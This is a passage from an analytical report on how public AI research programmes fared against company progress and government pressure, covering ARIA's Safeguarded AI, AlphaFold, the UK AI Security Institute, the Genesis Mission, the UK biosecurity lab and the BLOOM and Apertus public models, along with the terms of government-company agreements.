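ARIA published its reasons in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* on 28 November 2025. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, and that measurements by the non-profit METR showed the same. Many of the capabilities ARIA had meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive without its help. ARIA had seen this possibility in April, when it asked applicants to account for general AI progress in forecasting their own results.

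The decision took two conversations. Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that the selection would more likely than not produce no winner. Rowstron suggested stopping at once. Dalrymple agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, the chief executive, when they called him. Dalrymple recalled that applications were about to close at the time. The April call had set that deadline for 1 October, so ARIA probably made the decision some weeks before explaining it publicly.

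According to this account from the people who made the decision, no company had any part in it. The account also fits what Gur had told MPs on 3 September (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Gur expected parts of a programme's thesis to go stale within three to five years, and this one had lasted less than two.

### Where the money went

Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million went to tooling. That is more than ARIA had originally set aside for the software teams. The toolkit is now meant to help many AI agents write and check proofs at the same time, for software and computer hardware as well as physical systems. The theory work also continued, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least eleven such projects as active in September 2026, eight of them led from universities.

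ARIA then changed the applications area as well. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, it cancelled the next round of funding for fields such as energy and supply chains and moved to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA cited the growing ability of companies' models to find security flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 such flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks.

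ARIA wants to use the same abilities for defence by having AI write software along with a proof that the software is free of certain kinds of flaw. People can do this, but very slowly. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

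Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director in April 2026, and Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as routine, since Dalrymple had served almost three years of a limited term. Ammann had also helped run the programme from before its launch, so the handover does not explain the change of plan.

ARIA intends to release the toolkit as open source, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models with it. A company could ask a model to write a firewall and prove that it works, then reward the model only if the checker accepts the proof. This check is harder to cheat than an ordinary software test, because the proof has to cover every case, not just those tested. Dalrymple argued that both sides would gain, since models better at such proofs would make ARIA's tools more useful.

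### Sensible spending or a company agenda?

ARIA says its programmes should pursue things that are unlikely to happen without it. By late 2025 it no longer believed this of the machine-learning work, and it stopped after spending no more than £1 million on planning grants. Applicants also lost the time they had put in. Evidence that ARIA cited the following May supports its view that the work would happen without it, at least for software. In a test with 12,504 specifications, ordinary commercial and open models produced verified programs for 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs. The rate was 44 percent in a system for the language Rust and 27 percent in Lean, which mathematicians also use.

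These results provide little evidence about control systems for physical equipment, which the £18 million team would also have trained. ARIA has postponed most of that work until its tools improve, although companies have shown less interest in it than in software. The money therefore no longer duplicates companies' work, but ARIA has also delayed research that companies may never do.

The programme's purpose changed more than its budget did. In 2024, Dalrymple hoped to offer an alternative to the way companies deploy AI. Countries and companies might agree to use the most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers if the research took less than 15 years and kept at least 5 percent of AI's economic value. By 2026, Ammann thought a timely agreement had become less likely, and the programme aimed to help society withstand the AI that companies release. Both politics and companies' progress contributed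 to that change.

The programme's pace now depends largely on company models. The cybersecurity teams pick a new target every eight weeks, according to what AI can do by then. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* encouraged them to use "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 on computing per eight-week cycle. A project that runs from September 2026 to November 2027 has time for eight cycles, so computing would cost up to £1.6 million out of an award of about £3 million. Much of the computing money will probably pay for access to company models.

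Cancelling the £18 million award was probably the right decision, because ARIA had good evidence that it would be paying for something it could soon get anyway. ARIA also needed no company's consent and could have chosen another subject, so it still set its own direction. But it gave up the one planned organisation that could have adapted frontier models under public-interest rules, and it now relies more on company models. If ARIA returns to power grids and other physical systems before the programme ends in 2027, that will be a good sign that it can still pursue questions companies neglect.

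A conflict of interest arose later. In September 2026 ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, a post that covers the company's dealings with governments, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected to Clifford holding both posts, and he resigned from ARIA within days. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reported that he would stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while the government looked for a successor. ARIA had stopped the selection almost a year before he joined Anthropic, and Dalrymple's account does not mention him, so there is no sign that the job influenced that decision. The risk was that it would influence later decisions, because ARIA's teams may buy services from Anthropic.

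### AlphaFold and its public inputs

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and much of what it does in the body depends on that shape. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1971, researchers have deposited their measurements in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive with support from public funders in the United States, Europe and Japan. It held more than 170,000 structures by the end of 2020.

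Public money also supported CASP, a contest that was the main test of progress in predicting protein shapes. Every two years since 1994, its organisers, with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, have given teams the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes are known but not yet public. The teams predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, came first in 2018. In 2020 its AlphaFold 2 system achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

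AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank and public collections of sequences. DeepMind's 2021 paper in *Nature* reports that the final training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. A well-equipped university could have afforded that, though perhaps not all the earlier experiments. DeepMind's advantage probably came at least as much from its large, focused team of researchers and engineers as from its computing power. The Aghion-Dewatripont-Stein model would predict this for the last stages of a line of research.

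Academics soon rebuilt much of the system. Working from little more than DeepMind's presentation at the contest, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2 in accuracy. *Science* published it in July 2021, the same day DeepMind's paper and code came out. DeepMind had not released its training code, so Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University led a project, OpenFold, to write a version that anyone could train from scratch. The group then used OpenFold to study how the model learns, and found that it still worked well when trained on far less data.

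DeepMind released the next version on narrower terms.

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | July 2021 | May 2024 |
| Available with the paper | Code and trained parameters | A website with a daily limit on predictions |
| Available later | Parameters for commercial use, from January 2022 | Code, and parameters on request, from November 2024 |
| Commercial use | Allowed since January 2022 | Not allowed |
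| Training similar models on its predictions | Allowed | Not allowed |

AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. That makes it more valuable to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that developed it with DeepMind and has the same parent company. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting that *Nature* had published the paper without the code. DeepMind then promised to release the code within six months, and did so. The month the code came out, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that companies may use freely.

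Public research lost its lead in predicting protein shapes, but kept the means to continue. The data stayed public, and academic groups had enough skill and computing to rebuild each version of AlphaFold within months. In 2022 the contest's organisers dropped several categories that AlphaFold had made less useful, and added RNA and the binding of proteins to drug-like molecules. Researchers everywhere gained a tool years before academics would probably have built it, judging by DeepMind's lead over Baker's group, which came second in 2020.

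This outcome depended on the public archive. Academics will find the next advance much harder to reproduce if it requires measurements that drug companies keep private. Frontier language models are already hard for them to reproduce because developers seldom publish their training data and a single training run costs far more than AlphaFold's did.

### From the Foundation Model Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

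On 24 April 2023, the British government announced a taskforce for foundation models with an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the taskforce would be responsible for accelerating the country's capability in these models. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a law firm's summary, described models that would rival ChatGPT and build "sovereign" national capabilities. Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities* reported that the money was for foundation-model infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months.

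In their statement in insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), ministers already linked capability with safety, describing making foundation models safe and dependable as the most important skill Britain could build. Clifford, then ARIA's chair, advised the prime minister and the technology secretary on setting up the taskforce.

Within eight weeks, safety had become the taskforce's main task. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke of British leadership in "AI safety and development" in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth's brief was to advance safety research before an international summit later that year, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023).

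Cost may have been one reason for the change. The taskforce's £100 million was worth about $125 million at the time, roughly two-thirds of what Google spent that year on computing for Gemini Ultra alone. That was enough to fund useful safety work, but trying to match ChatGPT would have required much more within a year or two.

The government completed the change in two later documents. In November 2023, its policy paper on the new AI Safety Institute transferred the taskforce's safety research and testing to the institute. The technology department kept the taskforce's other two aims, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening national capability. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement gave more weight to crime and national security, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of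 speech.

The government therefore gained a capacity it had not planned. Few other public bodies can test frontier models in such depth, though the institute does so under voluntary agreements with the developers. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, one of its research leaders, praised its influence on how governments understand AI risks. He was leaving for family reasons, to start a non-profit for alignment research in California, so no company gained from his departure. His praise comes from an insider, but he also wrote that technical safety research was progressing too slowly.

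Other bodies have taken over the original aim of building national capability. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced another AI taskforce, chaired by Patrick Vallance, to direct strategy and promote growth. The Cabinet Office scheme for British AI companies and UKRI's new laboratories have the same aim but separate funding. In 2023 one team was supposed to build capability and make AI safe. The government now divides these tasks, so the institute does not have to judge models it helped to build.

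### The Alan Turing Institute

Ministers also redirected the Alan Turing Institute, but in this case they put pressure on a legally independent organisation that had been running for ten years. Employees alleged that Kyle, besides sending his letter of July 2025, had threatened to withdraw funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). The alleged threat was serious because the institute relied on public money, including £100 million that the government had announced in 2024.

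The minister, Kyle, was not to blame for all of the upheaval. Staff objected mainly to how their leaders ran the institute, and had signed their letter about it months before he intervened. Before he wrote, the institute had also planned to end most of its projects. In 2025 a group of whistle-blowers complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates British charities, that the leaders had misused public funds and failed to deliver the institute's mission.

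Jean Innes, the institute's chief executive, and Douglas Gurr, its chair, replied to Kyle on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" work on defence and national security and to build closer ties with those communities, which they called a duty "at this time of national need". Research on health and the environment would continue where it could support the government's missions and the interests of philanthropic and private funders. That condition leaves little room for subjects that matter to the institute's researchers but to none of its funders.

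Innes announced her resignation the following month. The institute had offered to do more defence work alongside its other research, but its public funder later went further and called for a single mission. By the end of November 2026, an academic review had found the institute on the right trajectory. The institute has survived as a public research body with a narrower purpose, and some of the work it gave up may continue at its partner universities.

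There is a reasonable argument for Kyle's position. A government that pays for most of an institute's work may expect help with national needs, and companies may neglect defence problems that have only one customer. But Kyle threatened the institute's funding to influence what it researched, a choice that a core grant is supposed to leave to the institute. Researchers there now have reason to expect that another minister could redirect their work again.

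### Who made the decisions and what survived

| Programme | What changed its direction | Who decided | Public capacity that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | Faster company progress and less hope of international agreement | The programme director and ARIA's executives | Theory, tooling and cybersecurity teams, but no organisation to adapt frontier models |
| Protein structure prediction | DeepMind's success | Each laboratory for itself, and the contest's organisers | The archive, the contest and groups able to rebuild new systems |
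| Foundation Model Taskforce | A new government purpose, first safety and then security | The prime minister and technology secretaries | A government team that tests frontier models |
| Alan Turing Institute | A minister's demand for defence work | The minister, then the institute's leaders and its public funder | An institute with a narrower mission |

Company progress redirected the first two programmes, and ministers redirected the other two. Neither kind of change was consistently more damaging. DeepMind's success left public researchers with better tools and most of their old resources, and the taskforce's change of purpose created a useful institution. The timing of a change mattered more than its source. ARIA stopped before it had chosen a machine-learning team, and the taskforce changed its purpose when it was eight weeks old, so neither had to close much existing work. The Turing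 Institute already had established research groups when it had to change.

Legal independence gave only partial protection. It allowed ARIA to cancel an £18 million award without asking a minister, but it could not keep the planned work from becoming redundant. The Turing Institute was also independent, but could not easily refuse the government that provided much of its income. The Protein Data Bank was safer than either because no single minister or company could have redirected it. Funders on three continents shared its cost, and anyone could copy its contents.

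## What agreements between governments and AI companies say

Written agreements between governments and AI companies are good evidence of what each side promised, but weak evidence of what either side did. The most important terms for a public programme's independence are what each side provides, whether it is required to, who picks the projects, who owns the data and results, who may publish, and what happens if a partner leaves.

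Many of these texts are memoranda of understanding, which are signed statements of intent to cooperate, usually without binding duties or payment. They leave most of these points open, though the partners may have settled them in separate contracts for individual projects.

### The executive order behind the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the US government's programme for speeding up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order puts the Department of Energy in charge and requires it to build a platform that combines the supercomputers at the department's national laboratories with cloud computing, federal scientific data and AI models.

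The government chooses the problems, and companies have no formal part in the choice. The energy secretary had to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and the White House science adviser coordinated additions from other agencies. The secretary must update the list every year.

On partnerships and intellectual property, the order sets no terms of its own. It tells the energy secretary to:

- write standard partnership agreements, including agreements on using data and sharing models
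- set policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions, including those from experiments that an AI directs
- apply strict security rules to outsiders who use federal data, models or computers
- vet those outsiders before giving them access

The secretary must also make sure that partnerships "maximize public benefit", a term the order does not define. The order does not give researchers a right to publish or require a departing company to hand anything over. It requires a yearly report to the president on the scope and results of the partnerships, the first due by 24 November 2026.

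These gaps do not necessarily favour companies. *Launching the Genesis Mission*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Carlton Fields, warned that taking part would probably bring expensive data and security obligations and limit a company's ownership of inventions. But the department did not have all its terms ready when it began signing up partners. Its March 2026 slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, still listed drafting intellectual property language for "lightweight agreements" as one team's task.

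### The 24 memoranda and the consortium

By then the department had signed memoranda with 24 organisations, according to *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). The signatories include the model developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and several cloud companies, but no universities. Only one term in the announcement protects the public side. It requires anything the partners produce for the mission to be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that it should not depend on one company's hardware design. The announcement does not mention ownership, publication or withdrawal.

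In *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it and the department had signed a memorandum agreeing to share information and coordinate their work, with specific projects left to later agreements. By this account, the memorandum gives neither side much power over the other.

OpenAI had already installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory shared by researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories. Because the government controls that computer, the government is better protected from a sudden loss of service than a customer who uses a model over the internet. OpenAI does not say whether the laboratories could keep the models if the partnership ended.

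More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tested frontier models on problems from their own fields during an event, and gave feedback to inform the development of future systems. These scientists, whose training and salaries the public had paid for, learned what the models could do for them and showed the companies where the models failed.

In February 2026 the department added a consortium of companies, universities and laboratories. RTI International, a non-profit research institute, runs it through a unit called TechWerx. According to *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), the consortium matches partners, publicises calls for proposals and hosts member-led working groups. One group covers developing and validating models, and another covers data standards. Companies in these groups could gain some influence over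 the agenda by helping to design the tests used to measure progress.

### The $5 billion

In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the mission had selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. On the same day, Kratsios released a report urging the government to direct research money to individual scientists and AI-ready systems rather than universities.

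If the 278 projects received all of the $5 billion, they would average $18 million each. That is more than the largest award in the Energy Department's main call for proposals, which offered $293 million in total. The call's smaller awards pay $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and its larger ones pay $6 million to $15 million over three years. So the $5 billion probably covers other spending, such as computers, and may include money that agencies had already planned to spend.

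The call lets department officials decide after about six months whether a team with a small award may compete for a large one. It also requires teams to work on one of the government's listed challenges, so a company that joins a team has less control over what it works on than one that builds a model for all 17 national laboratories.

### Reflection AI

Reflection AI, an American start-up, agreed in May 2026 to supply open-weight models for the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. According to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, the department can adapt the models to its own data, and the company will use the department's computers as the models go into use across Genesis projects. The announcement called the company the "foundational intelligence layer" of the national laboratories.

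Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, argued that scientists need full access to a model to understand and customise it, and that nobody can do scientific discovery on a closed one. The laboratories were already using OpenAI's closed models for research, so his claim about discovery is too strong. His case for full access is reasonable, because a laboratory that holds a model's parameters can repeat an old experiment with the same version years later.

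Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model when it made the agreement, so the department was relying on the company's plans. Reflection gained a prominent customer and the use of public computers. Axios did not report who would own the adapted models, or whether Reflection could use what it learned from them in its other products.

### Who could continue Genesis-Science-1?

The division of work is much clearer for Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific computing. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced the model in August as the first in a planned series. The department's partner is Arcee AI, an American company whose largest model has 400 billion parameters.

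Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* describes how the company and scientists at the national laboratories divide the work. Arcee secures the computing power, prepares the training data, trains the model and releases it. The scientists supply data and software, define typical research tasks, design the tests and check the results. Arcee then turns the approved material into "workbenches", practice environments that recreate a real research problem. One might contain an old Fortran program, conflicting logs and a half-finished simulation, and the model would have to work out what to try next.

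Universities, companies and other organisations can contribute too. Each applicant proposes terms for the use of its material, and reviewers consider the rights to that material before accepting it. The U.S. Department of Energy says it governs this review, with advice from academic, laboratory and industry partners. The first contributors had little time to negotiate, since applications for basic training data closed on 14 August and successful applicants had to deliver the data by 28 August.

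The planned release consists of the model's parameters, a technical report, and public workbenches and demonstrations. It does not include the full training data or the training code, so the model would be open-weight but not fully open. In their announcements, neither partner names a licence or says who will own the workbenches.

| If one partner left | The laboratories alone | Arcee alone |
|---|---|---|
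| Before release | Would keep their data, tasks and tests, but need another developer | Could finish a model, but without the laboratories' checks and perhaps without some of their data |
| After release | Could run and adapt the model, but not repeat its training | Could train a successor, but would need new scientific material and testers |

Arcee is better placed than the laboratories to build the next model, although they are better placed to use and judge this one. If Arcee left, the laboratories could still recover, because they have large computers and the department has invited other developers to contribute open-weight models that they could adapt. They would mainly lose time, along with whatever Arcee had learned from failed experiments.

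The department considers this risk on its page *About Genesis-Science-1*, which argues that laboratories may need to work "without a permanent dependency on an external API", an online service through which a company sells access to its model. Open weights meet that need for the finished model, but to protect the ability to make the next one, the department would also need the training code, the data and regular checkpoints, all of which Ai2 publishes for its Olmo models.

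### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026. The lab will begin with the early detection of new biological threats and the faster development of vaccines and treatments. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the contributions:

- The government will provide £100 million.
- OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, plus trusted access to its most capable relevant models.
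- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support.
- Google DeepMind will join research projects and "look to provide" access to its models.
- Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide access to its biology models and expertise.

The UK's AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes that philanthropists will add to its funding. Its formal independence should let it choose its own projects within its mission. The announcement does not say who will appoint the lab's board, who will own its inventions, whether a company may review a paper before publication, or how much notice a company must give before withdrawing. Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the announcement also did not give a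 director, site, start date or spending period for the government's £100 million.

Some of these terms may appear when the lab opens. The right to publish is especially important because the lab's remit includes biological risks that advances in AI make possible. Its researchers could discover that a donor's model helps people do something dangerous. The lab may have good reasons to keep the details of such a finding secret, but the donor should not make that decision.

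### What the credits are worth

The government describes the lab as having up to £300 million in backing. At list price, the two companies would provide £200 million of that, or 67 percent. But the cost to a company of giving away £100 million in credits is what it pays to run the models, plus perhaps some lost sales, rather than the full £100 million.

If G is the list price of the credits, C the government's cash and k the cost of serving the credits as a fraction of list price, the companies' share of the total is:

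kG / (C + kG)

If serving the credits costs 40 percent of list price, the companies would give £80 million out of £180 million, or 44 percent. The 40 percent is an assumption, since neither company has published the figure for this agreement.

| Assumed cost, as a share of list price | Cost to the companies | Companies' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £200 million | 67% |
| 50% | £100 million | 50% |
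| 40% | £80 million | 44% |
| 20% | £40 million | 29% |

The companies are therefore the larger contributors only if the credits cost them more than half the list price. That cost depends on how busy their chips are. A company with idle chips pays for little more than electricity, while one that must turn away paying customers loses nearly the full price. The calculation treats the whole £200 million as credits at list price, but Anthropic's part includes staff time, which costs more to provide. The Cabinet Office does not explain how the companies arrived at their totals. Anthropic offered "up to" £100 million, and if it gave half of that, the companies' share would be 60 percent at list price and 38 percent at the assumed cost.

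The credits may be worth a different amount to the lab. If it would have spent only £30 million of its own money on these models, the credits save it £30 million, even if it uses the models more because they are free. But the trusted access could be worth more than all the credits, because companies restrict their models' answers on dangerous biology and a public laboratory can't get those restrictions lifted just by paying.

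The cost to the companies measures their generosity, but the lab's dependence on them should be measured by what it would pay to replace their services. If both companies withdrew, replacing those services at market prices could cost the lab up to £200 million, twice its public funding. It could avoid much of that cost by switching to cheaper or open-weight models, provided that its methods worked with them.

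Computing time is a more flexible gift than model credits, because researchers can use it to run any model they can download. In October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million in computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own (The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026)). At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $50 million a year would buy 20 million GPU-hours, ten times the large academic allocation in the earlier example. Nvidia chose the general subject, but it has less reason than a model developer to fear the findings.

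### Britain's memoranda with AI companies

Before these gifts, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had signed memoranda with four large AI companies. It published all four texts, which makes them easier to assess than most of the Genesis agreements.

| Company | Date | What the company offers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Tools for public services, joint research on AI risks, data on how people use its models | Open |
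| Nvidia | June 2025 | Software, computing and training for university research on communications networks | Open |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Help for government in adopting AI, possible investment in infrastructure, technical information about its models | Open |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Priority access to its science models for researchers and to its frontier models for the AI Security Institute | 36 months |

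None of the agreements is legally binding, so either side can stop cooperating at any time. They also don't specify who would own or could publish the results of joint work. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025) leaves resources and timetables to later agreements, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) introduces most of its projects with the word "may".

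The most specific agreement is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). It names the science models that British researchers will get early access to, including AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. It creates no financial commitments and requires a separate agreement before the two sides process any personal data. It says that signing gives Google no advantage or disadvantage in future competitions for government contracts, and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest over them.

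DSIT needs such terms because it signs the memoranda, helps to choose suppliers for public services, and runs the AI Security Institute, which tests the same companies' models. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) said only that it did not prejudice future procurement decisions. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and the company described the work as building on the memorandum. This shows how an agreement that involves no money can lead to a commercial relationship, but it doesn't show that the choice was unfair, since Anthropic may have made the best offer.

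The UK AI Security Institute has its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind. According to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the memorandum covers shared data and joint publications, and the first research topics are how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects the economy. Joint publication makes results public, but an institute that both writes papers with a company and tests its models needs to keep the two kinds of work separate.

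### The Alignment Project

Some companies give cash to a fund that a public body runs. The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million for research on making advanced AI behave as people intend. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic also support it, along with British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropic funders, according to the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

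OpenAI's share of the fund is about 21 percent. The 60 projects in the first round received an average of £450,000 each, so OpenAI's money would cover about 12 of them. Without that money, the fund could still have supported most of the others.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications and invited 101 full proposals. Its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans, and other reviewers then judged the revised plans. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that OpenAI's grant did not influence the selection and paid for more projects that experts had already approved. The timing supports this, because decisions were due in November 2025 and OpenAI joined in February 2026.

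The fund's rules would allow companies more influence than OpenAI says it had. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to the grants it pays for. Applicants cannot negotiate the government's standard grant agreement. Researchers in the same programme could therefore have different rights over their results, depending on who funds them.

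Bias could come from advisers as well as companies. Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and one of the first grants went to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The institute says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, but it does not say in its announcement what part, if any, the advisory board played. Such overlaps will often occur in a field with few senior people, and a published rule on when advisers must step aside would deal with most of them.

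OpenAI gives a good reason for a company to pay for research it does not direct. It argues that commercial labs have the advantage in work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders may do better at theory and at ideas that don't fit any company's plans. The Aghion-Dewatripont-Stein model similarly predicts that academics explore more widely.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* is not permanent, despite support from companies. In February the institute said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. It now says on the project's website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Most of the first projects will last between six months and two years, so some teams may finish with no obvious place to apply for more funding.

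### Access and its price

Officials and companies defend these partnerships mainly on speed and access. Kratsios said AI would "dramatically increase the productivity" of American scientists. The companies already have the models, chips and engineers, and a public body starting from nothing would need years to build anything comparable. Some of what companies offer isn't for sale, including the early access to frontier models that the AI Security Institute needs for its tests.

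That argument is strongest for tests of closed models and for research that needs restricted biological capabilities. It is weaker for ordinary computing, which a government can buy from several suppliers or provide on its own machines. A programme that accepts free credits for work it could do on public computers saves money in the short term, but its staff may come to rely on one company's tools.

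Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that regulators who come to depend on OpenAI's tools may favour the company in policy decisions. It also noted that the memorandum left Britain free to accept a rival's offer. The government has since taken help from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, so no single company can easily dictate terms. But using several suppliers does not remove the conflict of interest, because every developer would benefit if the government were slower to regulate frontier models, and a department that relies on their goodwill for access has a reason not to annoy them.

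Public data could also improve private products. The Genesis order describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest collection of their kind and sets out plans to train models on them. Anthropic's British memorandum mentions building on the country's "data assets", and Google DeepMind's includes work on choosing which datasets to prepare for AI. None of these texts gives a company exclusive rights to any data. AlphaFold shows that a company's use of public data can benefit everyone, as long as the data stay open for others to build on. The risk is greater with unpublished government data, because a company with early access could train a closed model on data that its rivals and academic researchers could not use.

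Public bodies could reduce these risks by including three binding terms in their agreements. The first would keep credits valid for a year after a company withdraws, so that researchers have time to finish their studies or move to another model. The second would give researchers the right to publish after a short security review that the public body controls. The third would require a company that trains a model on unpublished government data to give the government a copy to keep and adapt. Companies would probably resist the third term for their best closed models. They have less reason to resist the first two, which would be a small burden if they intend to stay.

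## Cases of governments building models or paying companies to build them

Governments that want AI models of their own have tried three strategies. Public bodies in France, Switzerland and the European Union have built models. Britain is funding research that should need much less computing. South Korea, Japan, India, Canada and China have paid companies or invested in them.

### BLOOM, a one-off public model

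In 2022 a public supercomputer could still train one of the world's largest language models. According to *BLOOM* (2022), BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, trained a model with 176 billion parameters in three and a half months on Jean Zay, a machine funded by the French government. The project received a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. The model covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and BigScience documented the sources of its training text.

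Training BLOOM took about 4 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, took about six times as many. The BLOOM paper calls the model's performance competitive, but when Stanford compared 30 language models later in 2022, BLOOM ranked far below OpenAI's best model.

BigScience was a temporary workshop and ended as planned. Hugging Face, the company that coordinated it, employed many of the core engineers. By October 2023 three of them, Teven Le Scao, Thomas Wang and Lucile Saulnier, had joined the Paris start-up Mistral AI and co-written the paper on its first model. France kept the supercomputer, and anyone could still download BLOOM, but the state had never employed the team that built it and had no team of its own to train a successor.

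### Apertus

Switzerland's model, Apertus, has a more permanent institutional base. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, the supercomputing centre provided more than 10 million GPU-hours on its Alps supercomputer for this and other models. At $2.50 each, those hours would be worth more than $25 million. The universities' governing board and partners such as the telecommunications company Swisscom also provided money.

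*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that each of 4,096 GPUs processed 723 tokens a second when training the larger model. At that speed, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 5.8 million GPU-hours, or 59 days without interruptions. The run needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 16 times as many as BLOOM but a sixth as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model, released the year before.

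Public control allowed the team to set unusually strict rules for its data. The team used only publicly available text. If a website had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, the team removed its pages even from copies of the web made in earlier years. During training, the team left some tokens out of the model's scoring so that the model was never trained to reproduce a whole passage. This largely prevented word-for-word copying, even of passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

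The team published its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. It also described failed experiments, including an attempt to train with less precise numbers, as heise online's *Apertus tested* noted. Companies rarely publish such failures, though doing so can save other groups a lot of computing.

About 40 percent of Apertus's training text is in languages other than English. The text covers 1,811 languages, including Romansh, which few commercial developers have reason to support. The Swiss canton of Ticino now uses the model to translate sensitive administrative documents on its own systems.

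These choices came with weaker performance. The table gives average scores from tests by Hernández-Cano and colleagues. OLMo 2 is Ai2's fully open model, and Llama 3.3 is Meta's open-weight model.

| Type of test | Apertus 70B (September 2025) | OLMo 2 32B (March 2025) | Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.4 |
| Mathematics and coding | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 |
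| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 |
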